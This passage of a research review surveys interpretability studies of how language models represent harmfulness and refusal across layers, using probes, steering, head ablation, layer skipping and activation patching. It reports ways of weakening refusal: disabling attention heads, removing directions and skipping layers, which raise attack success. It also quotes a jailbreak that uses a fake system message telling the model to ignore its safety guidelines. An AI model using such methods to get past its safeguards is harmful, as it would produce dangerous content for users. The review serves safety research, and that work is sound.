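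Grouping the same prompts by their word frequencies put only 27% of the harmful ones in purely harmful groups, so vocabulary alone does not explain Rumbelow's result. But the harmful prompts came from safety test sets and the benign ones from a general collection of instructions, so other differences in style or subject may have contributed.

### Signals that rise and signals that fall

Jailbreak prompts often hide the request inside other text, so their wording may be a weaker sign of harm. In *NeuroBreak*, a paper about a visual tool for diagnosing jailbreaks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on 3,600 prompts from a jailbreak collection and tested it on another 400. Accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. It rose more slowly than in the 2024 study, as one would expect if disguised requests take more processing to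 recognise.

However, it is unclear what the probe was detecting, because the paper calls the label "harmful" but does not explain which jailbreak prompts counted as harmless. If the harmless class consisted of failed jailbreaks, the probe was predicting whether the model would comply. In the paper's case study of Llama-3-8B, successful and failed jailbreaks began to diverge around layer 11. Both groups contained harmful requests, so this divergence relates to whether the jailbreak succeeded.

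A forum report by Hoffend (2025), a student working alone, describes a signal that first rises and then falls. Hoffend gave Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant and a paraphrase of the base. The score at each layer was

$$S^{(l)} = d\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{base}}, h^{(l)}_{\text{variant}}\big) - d\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{base}}, h^{(l)}_{\text{paraphrase}}\big),$$

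where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. A positive score means that the variant changed the hidden state more than a harmless rewording did.

In four of the five categories, the base was benign and the variant harmful. For example, one base prompt was a question about accessing a computer for an authorised security audit, and its variant was a question about how to copy the password database unnoticed. In these four categories, the score peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6–13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreak sets, the score peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. One interpretation Hoffend considers is that the model recognises a jailbreak and later layers override the recognition.

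The jailbreak score probably measured the effect of the added jailbreak text rather than harm. In Hoffend's example, the base prompt is "How do I break into a car?" and the variant is the same question after a fake system message telling the model to ignore its safety guidelines. Both prompts contain the same request and differ only in the added message. Hoffend also notes that the experiment lacked benign prompts with similar formatting, which would show whether the formatting alone produces the fall. The result is exploratory and covers one model, and no intervention tested whether the fall affects the answer.

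Other papers also disagree about the later layers. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's Phi-3, the estimated probability that a request disguised as a film script was harmful stayed above 60% up to layer 10, fell sharply by layer 12 and ended near zero. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also finds that the jailbreak signal is strongest in the intermediate layers. But *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average score of harmful prompts rises steadily from layer 8 to layer 32.

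A detector's score may fall in the later layers for several reasons. The model may have stopped representing harm, it may hold the same information in a form the detector cannot read, or the detector's signal may shrink relative to everything else in the hidden state as the model prepares its next word. Training a fresh probe at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does safety come before understanding?

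Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the most direct claim about whether meaning or harmfulness appears first in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*. They studied three models that accept both images and text: LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. In their account, early layers detect danger, middle layers develop semantic understanding, and late layers prepare the wording of the output. If so, these models would be vulnerable because they assess safety before fully understanding the input.

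To locate the perception of danger, Wang and colleagues examined attention heads, the units within each layer that separately gather information from other tokens. They ran each model on 100 harmful inputs that it refused and found the main direction, $u$, of its final-layer hidden states. They then disabled one head $h$ and found the new main direction, $u_{-h}$. The head's score was the angle between the two:

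$$R(h) = \angle\,(u,\,u_{-h}).$$

If $u$ is (1, 0) and disabling a head turns it to (0.94, 0.34), that head scores about 20 degrees. A high score means the head has a large effect on the final hidden states, but that effect may be unrelated to safety. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with 100 ordinary questions about photographs and dropped the heads that also ranked near the top for those questions. The ten highest-scoring heads that remained were concentrated in the earlier layers.

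They then disabled the top five heads and tested the models on harmful inputs that the unmodified models had refused. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful inputs that a model answers, rose by 59 percentage points for LLaVA and 67 for MiniGPT-v2. This test left out the harmful inputs that the models answered without modification. The unmodified LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 already answered 98% and 99% of MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful image-and-text questions.

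The test shows that refusal of those inputs depended on a few early heads, but it doesn't show that the heads recognised harm. Refusal could depend just as much on heads that only carry the text of an image forward to later layers. Scoring also relied on refusal phrases, so garbled replies could count as successful attacks. The paper's description of the test doesn't include a comparison with disabling five random heads.

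To study semantic understanding, Wang and colleagues plotted hidden states with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar states close together on a two-dimensional map. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and benign inputs were mixed in the early layers, separated into clusters near layer 15, and mixed again in deeper layers. They also used the logit lens to measure the share of readable words among the top five tokens. This share fluctuated at first, then rose quickly after layer 15 in LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. They interpreted the rise as the point where the model shifts from understanding the input to wording its response.

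Neither measurement tests comprehension. Separating harmful from benign inputs tests harmfulness recognition, so a model could pass by detecting a dangerous topic without understanding what the user wanted, or fail despite understanding every request if it represented harm only faintly. The count of readable words does not check whether those words relate to the request. The study compares where removing heads disrupts refusal with where harm becomes visible on a map, but it does not locate understanding relative to either.

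The map also doesn't reliably show at which layer harm becomes readable. At MiniGPT-v2's output, after the clusters had merged again, a linear probe correctly classified 98.7% of the MM-SafetyBench inputs and 86.8% of those from VLGuard, another safety test. Harm may also be readable well before layer 15. MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA are built on Llama-2-7B, and Zhou and colleagues' linear classifier was 98% accurate after three layers of that model's chat version, although on text alone.

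### The remedy

Wang and colleagues proposed to give the early layers the benefit of the later ones. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, they replaced each token's state at layer 13 with its projection onto the state at layer 15:

$$h_{13}' = \frac{h_{13}^{\top} h_{15}}{h_{15}^{\top} h_{15}}\, h_{15}.$$

The fraction is a single number, so the new state is $h_{15}$ rescaled, possibly with its sign flipped. In effect, the model runs this rescaled copy of its layer-15 state through layers 14 and 15 again. For Qwen-VL, the researchers projected layer 17 onto layer 18. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's output scores and had the system refuse whenever the classifier's probability of harm was above 0.5.

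Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 98.9% to 1.3% for MiniGPT-v2, from 97.9% to 0.6% for LLaVA and from 91.5% to 0.1% for Qwen-VL. Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed little, falling by about 2.6 points at most. But the refusals come from the added classifier, and even without the projection, a linear probe already identified between 97.5% and 99.8% of the MM-SafetyBench inputs, depending on the model.

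The projection made more difference on VLGuard, where it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 59.2% to 94.4%. It also worked with other pairs of layers. In Qwen-VL, using a state from layer 7 to modify layer 9 moves information from an earlier layer to a later one, yet overall accuracy was still 95.7%, compared with 98.5% for the recommended pair. The projection can make harmful inputs easier to classify, but this does not show that the original models classified inputs as safe or harmful too early.

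### Readable layers and layers that affect the answer

Removing the harmfulness signal at the first layer where a probe can detect it may not change the model's reply. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured both detection and the effect of removal in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts speech and has 28 language-model layers. They recorded 588 harmful requests as speech and paired each with a benign one on a related subject. At each layer they tested, they computed the harmful-minus-benign direction at the last prompt token.

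They measured the model's leaning towards refusal from its scores for the first word of the reply:

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the score for token $t$, $R$ contains tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains tokens that begin an answer, such as "Sure". When $G$ falls by 1, the odds of a refusal opening fall by a factor of about 2.7.

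Projections onto the direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly at every layer tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing the direction lowered $G$ by only 0.10 at layer 8, which cuts the odds by about a tenth, but by 7.10 at layer 16, which divides the odds by about 1,200. The effect peaked at layer 17. A study that used only probes would have found no important difference between layers 8 and 16.

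The size of the effect depends on the wording of the benign prompts. Foo and Lee generated these from templates but used natural requests for the harmful prompts, so the direction may partly reflect that difference. With natural benign prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, which was still much larger than the 0.03 at layer 8. The model also refused the harmful requests, so the direction mixes harm with refusal.

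A layer can matter even if removing the signal there has little effect, because later layers may recover it from other tokens or from other parts of the hidden state. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, $G$ fell by 6.01. This is consistent with such recovery but not conclusive, because removing the direction at layer 15 alone also had a large effect.

Rumbelow found a similar mismatch in text models after taking the part of each hidden state associated with harmful groups and replacing it with the average for benign groups. At layer 14, this made Gemma-2-2B answer 28 of 32 harmful requests (88%) and Llama-3.1-8B answer 29. Neither model had answered any before. At layer 18, where Gemma separated harmful and benign prompts most clearly, the same change made it answer only 22%.

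Experiments using other methods also identify different layers as causally important. Zhao, Li and Sun (2023), in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, found that skipping layer 3 of Llama-2-13B had the largest effect on its response to harmful prompts. In *SafeDepth* (2026), harm was readable at layer 16 (AUROC 0.946), but changing a later layer could still reverse refusal. Li and colleagues scaled each layer's output up and down and counted refusals. The most influential layer across languages was layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 9 in Llama-3-8B, 19 in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Qwen3-32B. Skipping or scaling a layer disrupts everything it does, so an early layer may matter because later layers depend on its output to process the prompt at all.

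Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, report that replacing hidden states had almost no effect in the middle layers of six small models and a larger effect in late layers. This is hard to interpret because they say they replaced every token's hidden state at a layer with the state from a matched harmless prompt. If so, everything after that layer would run as it did for the harmless prompt, and the effect should be equally complete at every layer. They may instead have replaced only part of each state.

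### Where the task itself appears

The closest experiments to a layer-by-layer test of comprehension use harmless tasks that the model must infer from a few worked examples. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), researchers trained decoders to identify the task from hidden states at different layers and tokens of Google's Gemma 3 models. They also patched hidden states into prompts without examples. In models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, states from the middle layers generally restored the most accuracy on the task. The patching provides causal evidence, which decoding alone does not, because the patched states led the model to perform the task.

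*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very small six-layer model. After accounting for other factors, the task explained only 3–5% of the variation in hidden states in the first two layers. This rose to about 70% in the next two layers, then fell to about 42% by the last as more of the hidden state went into predicting the next token. This late fall resembles some of the harm trajectories, although nothing was suppressing the task in this model.

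Different parts of a task can also appear in different layers. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested a model on two-step tasks, cutting off its access to the worked examples from a chosen layer onwards. The model picked up the rule for the first step in earlier layers than the rule for the second. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B groups visual puzzles mainly by grid layout in early layers and increasingly by the required action in later ones. Comprehension is therefore unlikely to happen in a single layer. A model might represent the subject of a request before it represents what the user wants done with it.

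These results suggest that the task becomes prominent in roughly the same middle layers as harm, so they don't support the claim that one comes first. They may not fully apply to harmful requests, which usually arrive as instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that models use partly different attention heads to infer a task from instructions than to infer it from examples.

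A direct test would vary the task and the harm independently, for instance by asking a model to translate, summarise or write both harmful and benign material on the same subjects. Researchers could then train one decoder for the task and another for harm at the same tokens and layers, and patch each signal separately to see which ones the reply depends on.

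## Are harmfulness and refusal represented separately?

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it is hard to tell whether a hidden state reflects harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore studied cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, because the hidden state can then match only one of the two. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, disabled the attention heads on which refusal seems to depend and examined the hidden states that remained. Both groups conclude that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The evidence that the two have different directions is stronger than the evidence that either can change without affecting the other.

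### Harm at one token, behaviour at another

Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They sorted direct requests, without jailbreak wording, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

The harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered served as reference groups. For each mistake, the researchers measured which reference group its hidden state was closer to. One version of the measure is a difference between two cosine similarities:

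$$s(x) = \cos\big(h(x),\, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h(x),\, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of a reference group at the same layer and token. If a request has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first centre and 0.7 with the second, its score is 0.1, which places it on the side of the refused harmful requests. The result depended on the token:

| Mistake | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last prompt token |
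|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its representation of the request grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token, but by whether the model refused at the last prompt token. The template tokens in between contain nothing from the user, so the difference comes from what the model computes there. Zhao and colleagues examined these tokens because deleting them from the prompt made models refuse harmful requests much less often.

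They also examined the other template tokens and a few tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where, in every model, both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched whether the request was harmful.

The researchers point out another explanation for the result at the last prompt token, which grouping alone cannot rule out. By that token, the model may have misclassified a harmful request as harmless, and answered it for that reason. Its hidden states would still reflect its classification of harm, which would match its behaviour.

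### The two belief scores

Zhao and colleagues then compared two scores for each request, which they call the model's "belief" of harmfulness and its "belief" of refusal. Each score measures only which reference group a hidden state is closer to. The harmfulness score uses the hidden state at the last instruction token, and the refusal score uses the one at the last prompt token. A harmful request that the model answers can therefore have a positive harmfulness score and a negative refusal score, and a harmless request that it refuses can have the reverse.

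The harmfulness and refusal scores did not always agree on ordinary requests, and the harmfulness score was often correct even when the model wrongly refused or complied. The same pattern appeared for some jailbreaks, and the researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard.

The names of the scores depend on which reference group the requests that the model handled wrongly were closer to. Both scores use the same two groups, which differ in both harm and refusal, so the calculation alone doesn't establish that one score measures harm and the other behaviour. Alarming words in some of the harmful requests that a model answered could place those requests near the refused group at the last instruction token, even if the model hadn't recognised any harm.

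### Asking about harm during steering

Steering is a stronger test, but ordinary requests are unsuitable for it. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the two directions represent different things.

They therefore designed a reply-inversion test, which states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks the model whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "Certainly" normally opens a helpful reply and "No" resembles a refusal, so the test reverses the usual link between harm and refusal words.

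Zhao and colleagues give these outcomes in their slides:

| User wants to make | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction led to refusals on ordinary requests and to "Certainly" on the question about the cake. A direction that made the request seem harmful would produce both results, because the expected response to a harmful request is a refusal in the first setting and "Certainly" in the second. Promoting refusal words alone would not produce both.

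The refusal direction produced negative words in both settings. The bomb question provides stronger evidence, because the direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, it should have reinforced "Certainly".

The cake question is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" as a sign that the model still judged the cake harmless. But this direction also promotes the word "No", so the model would probably have said it whether or not it judged the cake harmful.

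A reader of the researchers' online write-up objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would be declining to answer. The reader argued that if steering along the refusal direction mostly produced "No", it had failed to cause a real refusal, which casts doubt on the direction's name.

The researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers. They said the direction is named for what it does, and that its effect is shallow because it makes the model produce words with a refusing sense, while the context determines which ones. They left open whether models represent declining as a concept at all. If the prompt didn't demand one of two words, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No".

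The objection does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction. But it means the test can show only that the refusal direction promotes negative replies, not that it represents a decision to decline.

Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A stricter test on Llama compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same size. The harmfulness direction reversed no answers in this test and pushed them towards "safe", so Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

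### Isolating a recognition axis and an execution axis

Wu and colleagues tried to remove refusal from the computations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B before measuring harm. They used an existing search method to find a small set of attention heads that appeared responsible for refusal. The method selected heads by how strongly they shifted the model's representation of harmful requests relative to benign ones. The researchers then ran harmful and benign prompts twice, once normally and once with those heads disabled.

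Their method assumes that a hidden state is a sum of separate parts. Besides ordinary language content, it can contain harm, refusal and what they call structural artefacts, meaning by-products of the heads that appear whether or not the prompt is harmful. Invented values for harm, refusal and artefacts, in that order, show how the method is meant to work:

| Prompt | Heads working | Heads disabled |
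|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 3, 2) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Benign | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |

The recognition axis comes from the right-hand column. With the heads disabled, the harmful and benign prompts differ only in harm, by (4, 0, 0). Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate the two sets of hidden states and used its weights as the axis.

Finding the execution axis takes two rounds of subtraction. For the harmful prompt, subtracting the disabled state from the working one gives (0, 3, 2), which contains refusal and artefacts. The same subtraction for the benign prompt gives (0, 0, 2), which contains only artefacts. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the double difference, (0, 3, 0), which contains only refusal. In practice, the researchers trained a second probe to separate the two sets of subtracted states.

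The method works only if disabling the heads removes refusal and leaves harm unchanged. Suppose the heads also carry some information about harm, so that disabling them changes the harmful prompt's state to (3, 0, 0). The double difference is then (1, 3, 0), and the execution axis contains harm as well as refusal. This is plausible because the search favoured heads that help distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

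### From −0.9 to chance

Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two axes at each layer. It began at about −0.9 in the early layers, where the axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, and rose towards zero in the deep layers. The deep-layer values came close to the range they found for 1,000 pairs of random vectors. Wu and colleagues describe an early "reflex", in which recognition and refusal are linked, followed by a later separation that allows a model to recognise harm without refusing.

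The early value may be partly a product of the arithmetic. Let $m$ and $b$ be the average hidden states for harmful and benign prompts with the heads working, and $m'$ and $b'$ the averages with the heads disabled. The double difference can be rearranged:

$$(m - m') - (b - b') = (m - b) - (m' - b').$$

The last bracket, which is subtracted, is the difference that the recognition axis captures. Suppose that disabling the heads slightly increases the gap between harmful and benign prompts at some early layer, from 4 to 4.5 along the harm coordinate. The double difference is then −0.5, and its cosine similarity with the recognition axis is −1, although the example contains no refusal signal. A strongly negative cosine is therefore not enough by itself to establish a reflex, though Wu and colleagues used probe weights instead of averages, so this may not be what happened in their experiment.

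The deep-layer result is weak for a different reason, because two poorly estimated directions will tend to look unrelated even if the true directions are similar. The study's probes were trained on only 40 samples, while each hidden state contains thousands of numbers. One check is to estimate the same direction from two separate halves of the data and compare the results. Reblitz-Richardson did this for refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B, using 400 prompts of each kind, and found a reliability of 0.99.

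Other studies also find low similarity between the harm and refusal directions, though not the same pattern across layers. In *HARC* (2026), the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the later part of Wu and colleagues' account. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in hidden states that accompanies refusal. The absolute cosine never exceeded 0.10 at any layer, so the two were not strongly opposed in the early layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports weak similarity over longer conversations, although its second direction separated successful attacks from failed ones.

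Harmfulness and refusal directions can easily have a low cosine similarity when they are taken from different tokens. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the instruction token, a standardised version of the cosine was 0.977. These two directions were almost the same because the prompts used to compute them overlapped so much.

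The last prompt token also differs from the tokens of the request. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that hidden states at the point where the answer begins vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three models measured there. Directions taken from such different positions will tend to be unrelated, whatever they represent. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that changing only the extraction method rotated a harm direction by 73 degrees. The behaviour of the steered models is therefore better evidence for separate signals than the angle between the directions.

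### Does steering recognition leave refusal alone?

Wu and colleagues claim a double dissociation, which means that each of two quantities can change while the other stays the same. To test the recognition axis, they wrote 100 prompts that could be read as innocent or harmful. Half asked for a story and half for instructions. One asks for a story that begins with a person pouring a liquid into a container while no one is looking. They added the axis to the model's hidden states and counted how often its reply reflected the harmful reading.

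| Model | Harmful readings out of 100 | Refused | Answered with a warning | Answered without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

Without steering, none of the harmful readings ended in refusal. With steering, about 93% did on Mistral and 94% on Qwen. Changing recognition therefore changed refusal too, so the two were not dissociated in these models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument for a dissociation on Llama.

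The Mistral and Qwen results also leave it unclear what the axis represents. Refusals counted as harmful readings, and they make up nearly all the evidence that steering changed the models' interpretation. Steering along a refusal direction could have produced much the same numbers.

Llama does look different, because it usually wrote something dark and added a warning. In one example, the text moved from a calm description of deep blue water to the smell of burning trash. But chat models often write grim stories without steering, so a grim interpretation of a story prompt gives them little reason to refuse. Wu and colleagues say that refusal stayed inactive because the prompts did not break the rules. In their examples, Llama did refuse the instruction prompts. One asked for an effective way to silence someone, and the steered model treated it as a request to do harm.

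A second test disabled the refusal heads and added the recognition axis at up to 20 times its normal strength. The output became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This shows that a stronger harm signal cannot produce refusal without those heads. It doesn't show that harm recognition and refusal are independent in an intact model, where the harm signal may trigger refusal through those heads.

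For the other half of the double dissociation, Wu and colleagues added the execution axis to benign prompts from two public collections, Alpaca and Guanaco. The models had refused none of these prompts before this change.

| Model | Alpaca prompts refused | Guanaco prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 28% |

The axis affected refusal strongly in Llama but only weakly in the other two models. These figures measure only refusal, and showing that harmfulness is represented separately also requires evidence that harmfulness recognition stayed the same. A test like reply inversion could have provided that evidence.

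The steering results fit the view that language models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, and that the first normally feeds into the second. Adding the harmfulness signal caused refusals in Zhao and colleagues' models and in two of Wu and colleagues' three. The two signals are not independent, but the models' mistakes show that they do not always match.

### The missing test of comprehension

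Both main studies separate harmfulness recognition from refusal, but neither tests comprehension independently. Zhao and colleagues used direct requests that their models could probably understand, but did not check this by asking for a paraphrase, so a model may have answered some harmful requests because it misunderstood them. The reply-inversion question doesn't test comprehension either, because it is about harm rather than what the user wants.

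Wu and colleagues' ambiguous prompts come closer to testing comprehension, but their results have two possible explanations. When steering makes the model treat a question about keeping someone quiet as one about hurting them, the model may have changed its interpretation of the request, or it may have kept the same interpretation and classified it as more harmful. Asking the steered model to restate each request would help distinguish these explanations.

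The distinction affects which repair a model needs. The harm-gap study, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, notes that if the harm signal is intact but unused, developers need to repair its link to refusal. If the signal has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. Neither repair is clearly right for a model that has misread the request.

### How the directions arise in training

Ai2 publishes copies of its OLMo models saved throughout training, so researchers can follow these signals over time. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi examined 39 of these checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B. The checkpoints run from the untrained model through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which makes it a chat assistant. For each of seven kinds of harm, they computed the direction from harmless requests to harmful ones at layer 15.

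These directions separated held-out harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly even in the untrained model, which had random weights. That model cannot have recognised harm, so the separation must have come from words that were more common in one group. When the researchers tested general harmful requests against benign versions with the same structure, the untrained model scored near chance, and performance rose over training.

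The different kinds of harm never merged into a single direction. Violence, financial crime, drug-related crime and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight group, while privacy violations stayed separate from it. Zhao and colleagues had also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which is another difference between the two signals.

The directions changed in phases during pretraining, and the largest single shift came at supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example conversations. They changed little in the remaining stages. Some of the structure predated fine-tuning, since directions from about 80,000 training steps onwards also separated harmful from harmless requests in the finished chat model. However, this test did not control for wording.

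Pace and colleagues took the directions from six checkpoints and added them to the finished model to find out when they became able to influence behaviour. The earliest directions mostly produced incoherent text. Those from about 100,000 steps onwards had modest, predictable effects on refusal, and those from post-training had much stronger effects. The experiment tests how the finished model responds to older directions, so it does not show that the model used them at the earlier stages.

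Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and benign questions. Steering towards harmfulness raised refusal to nearly 100% in some cases, but steering away from it lowered refusal only modestly. Pace and colleagues suggest that harmfulness is only one input to refusal, so reducing it isn't enough to stop the model from refusing. They acknowledge that they measured only refusal, not the model's judgement of harm.

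The refusal direction seems to form later, mostly during post-training, although a weak precursor exists by late pretraining. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson compared the chat model's refusal direction with one computed from the same kind of contrast before post-training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice the upper end of the range for matched random directions (0.070). Across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, it stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

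Harm directions are better preserved through chat training in most models. Llorente-Saguer measured them over the tokens of the request in small models from four families, before and after chat training. In three families, the directions rotated by 17 to 39 degrees, and the direction measured before training still detected harm nearly as well as one measured afterwards. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees and the earlier one became clearly less accurate.

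Reblitz-Richardson also followed three directions that distinguish moral content from neutral text in OLMo-3. Fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757 with their earlier form). Reblitz-Richardson calls this preserved "moral comprehension", but separating moral from neutral text does not test whether a model understands a request. Still, the general reorganisation during fine-tuning is too small to explain the refusal direction's cosine of 0.155. Some of the remaining difference may arise because Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal at a chat-template token, which has no special role until a model has learned to hold conversations.

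## What changes when hidden states, layers or weights are altered?

If models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, some part of the computation must link the two. Damaging that part should make a model answer requests it still recognises as harmful. Researchers have tested this by skipping layers, deleting weights and moving hidden states between runs. Most of these experiments measure refusal and some sign of harm recognition, but only a few give evidence about whether the model understands the request.

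### Skipping layers

Some language models save computation by skipping layers for some tokens. *SafeDepth*, an October 2026 paper, reports that this can weaken refusal. It compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, with FlexiDepth, a modified version in which a small added network selects which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.67% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, compared with 8.33% for the original. FlexiDepth scored only 1.4 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause.

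The researchers then switched the skipped layers back on, either while the model read the prompt or while it wrote the answer. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Skipped layers restored | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Benign requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
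| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While answering | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Most of the harmful answers on WildJailbreak therefore came from skipping layers while the model read the prompt. However, restoring only those layers also more than doubled refusals of benign requests, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Restoring the layers in both phases kept harmful answers low without this side effect. The four WildJailbreak rates may also come from different sets of prompts, because the first corresponds to 40 of 96, but none of the other three matches a whole number out of 96.

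Which layer was restored mattered more than how many were. In a separate test, FlexiDepth initially gave harmful answers to 50.0% of prompts. Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut this to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Restoring layer 18 only while the model answered also made no difference.

### A readable harm signal and a later decision

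The skipped layers might help the model recognise harm, or they might help it act on harm it has already recognised. To find out, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state at the last prompt token. On held-out prompts, the layer 16 probe separated harmful from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. By the layer 20 probe's measure, the model recognised 62 of 200 harmful prompts as harmful but still gave harmful answers to them. This count is weaker evidence of recognition if the probe also often flags harmless prompts.

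The causal test changed one layer at a time while the model read the prompt. In one example, the user asked for a fake news report about a government disaster. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer. In another, the user asked for an exposé built on unverified claims, and the model refused when it ran layer 20 and complied when it skipped it. The layer-16 probe had strongly flagged both prompts as harmful. Skipping the later layer changed whether the model refused, but it could not have changed the probe's reading, because layer 16 finishes before layers 20 and 21 begin.

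Such reversals were rare. In cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. For most refusals, no single later layer tested was necessary, perhaps because other layers could perform the same function.

These results cannot show which of a skipped layer's operations supports refusal. They also come from models modified to skip layers, and an ordinary model, which always runs every layer, may depend less on any one of them.

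### One harmful state in a benign run

*SafeDepth* also includes an activation-patching example with two prompts on the same topic. The benign prompt was a request for a tutorial teaching developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities (weaknesses in how software checks a user's identity). The harmful prompt was a request for a tutorial teaching attackers to exploit them.

The researchers ran the harmful prompt and saved the hidden state at its last token after layer 16. They then ran the benign prompt, replaced the hidden state at the same position with the saved one, and let the model continue without further changes.

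Without the patch, the model began the tutorial for developers. With the patch, it first said that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then gave a general outline of how developers can find and repair the vulnerabilities. This answer opened like a refusal but still addressed the benign task rather than the attackers' version.

Two controls help interpret this result. When the researchers saved the benign prompt's own state and put it back, the model gave exactly the same answer as before, so the procedure itself had not disturbed the run. When they inserted a random vector of the same length, the refusal-like opening did not appear, so not every disruption of that size causes it.

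The model probably kept to the benign task because the patch changed only one token's hidden state, so later layers could still attend to the unchanged hidden states of the words in the benign request. The on-topic answer is evidence that the model still understood the request while its readiness to refuse changed.

It is less clear what the transferred state contained. Zhao and colleagues had found that states at the last prompt token group by whether the model refuses, so the harmful prompt's state may have encoded refusal, harm, or both. Transferring the state from a harmful prompt that the model answers would help separate these possibilities. This is also a single example, and the model answered hesitantly rather than refusing completely.

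### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

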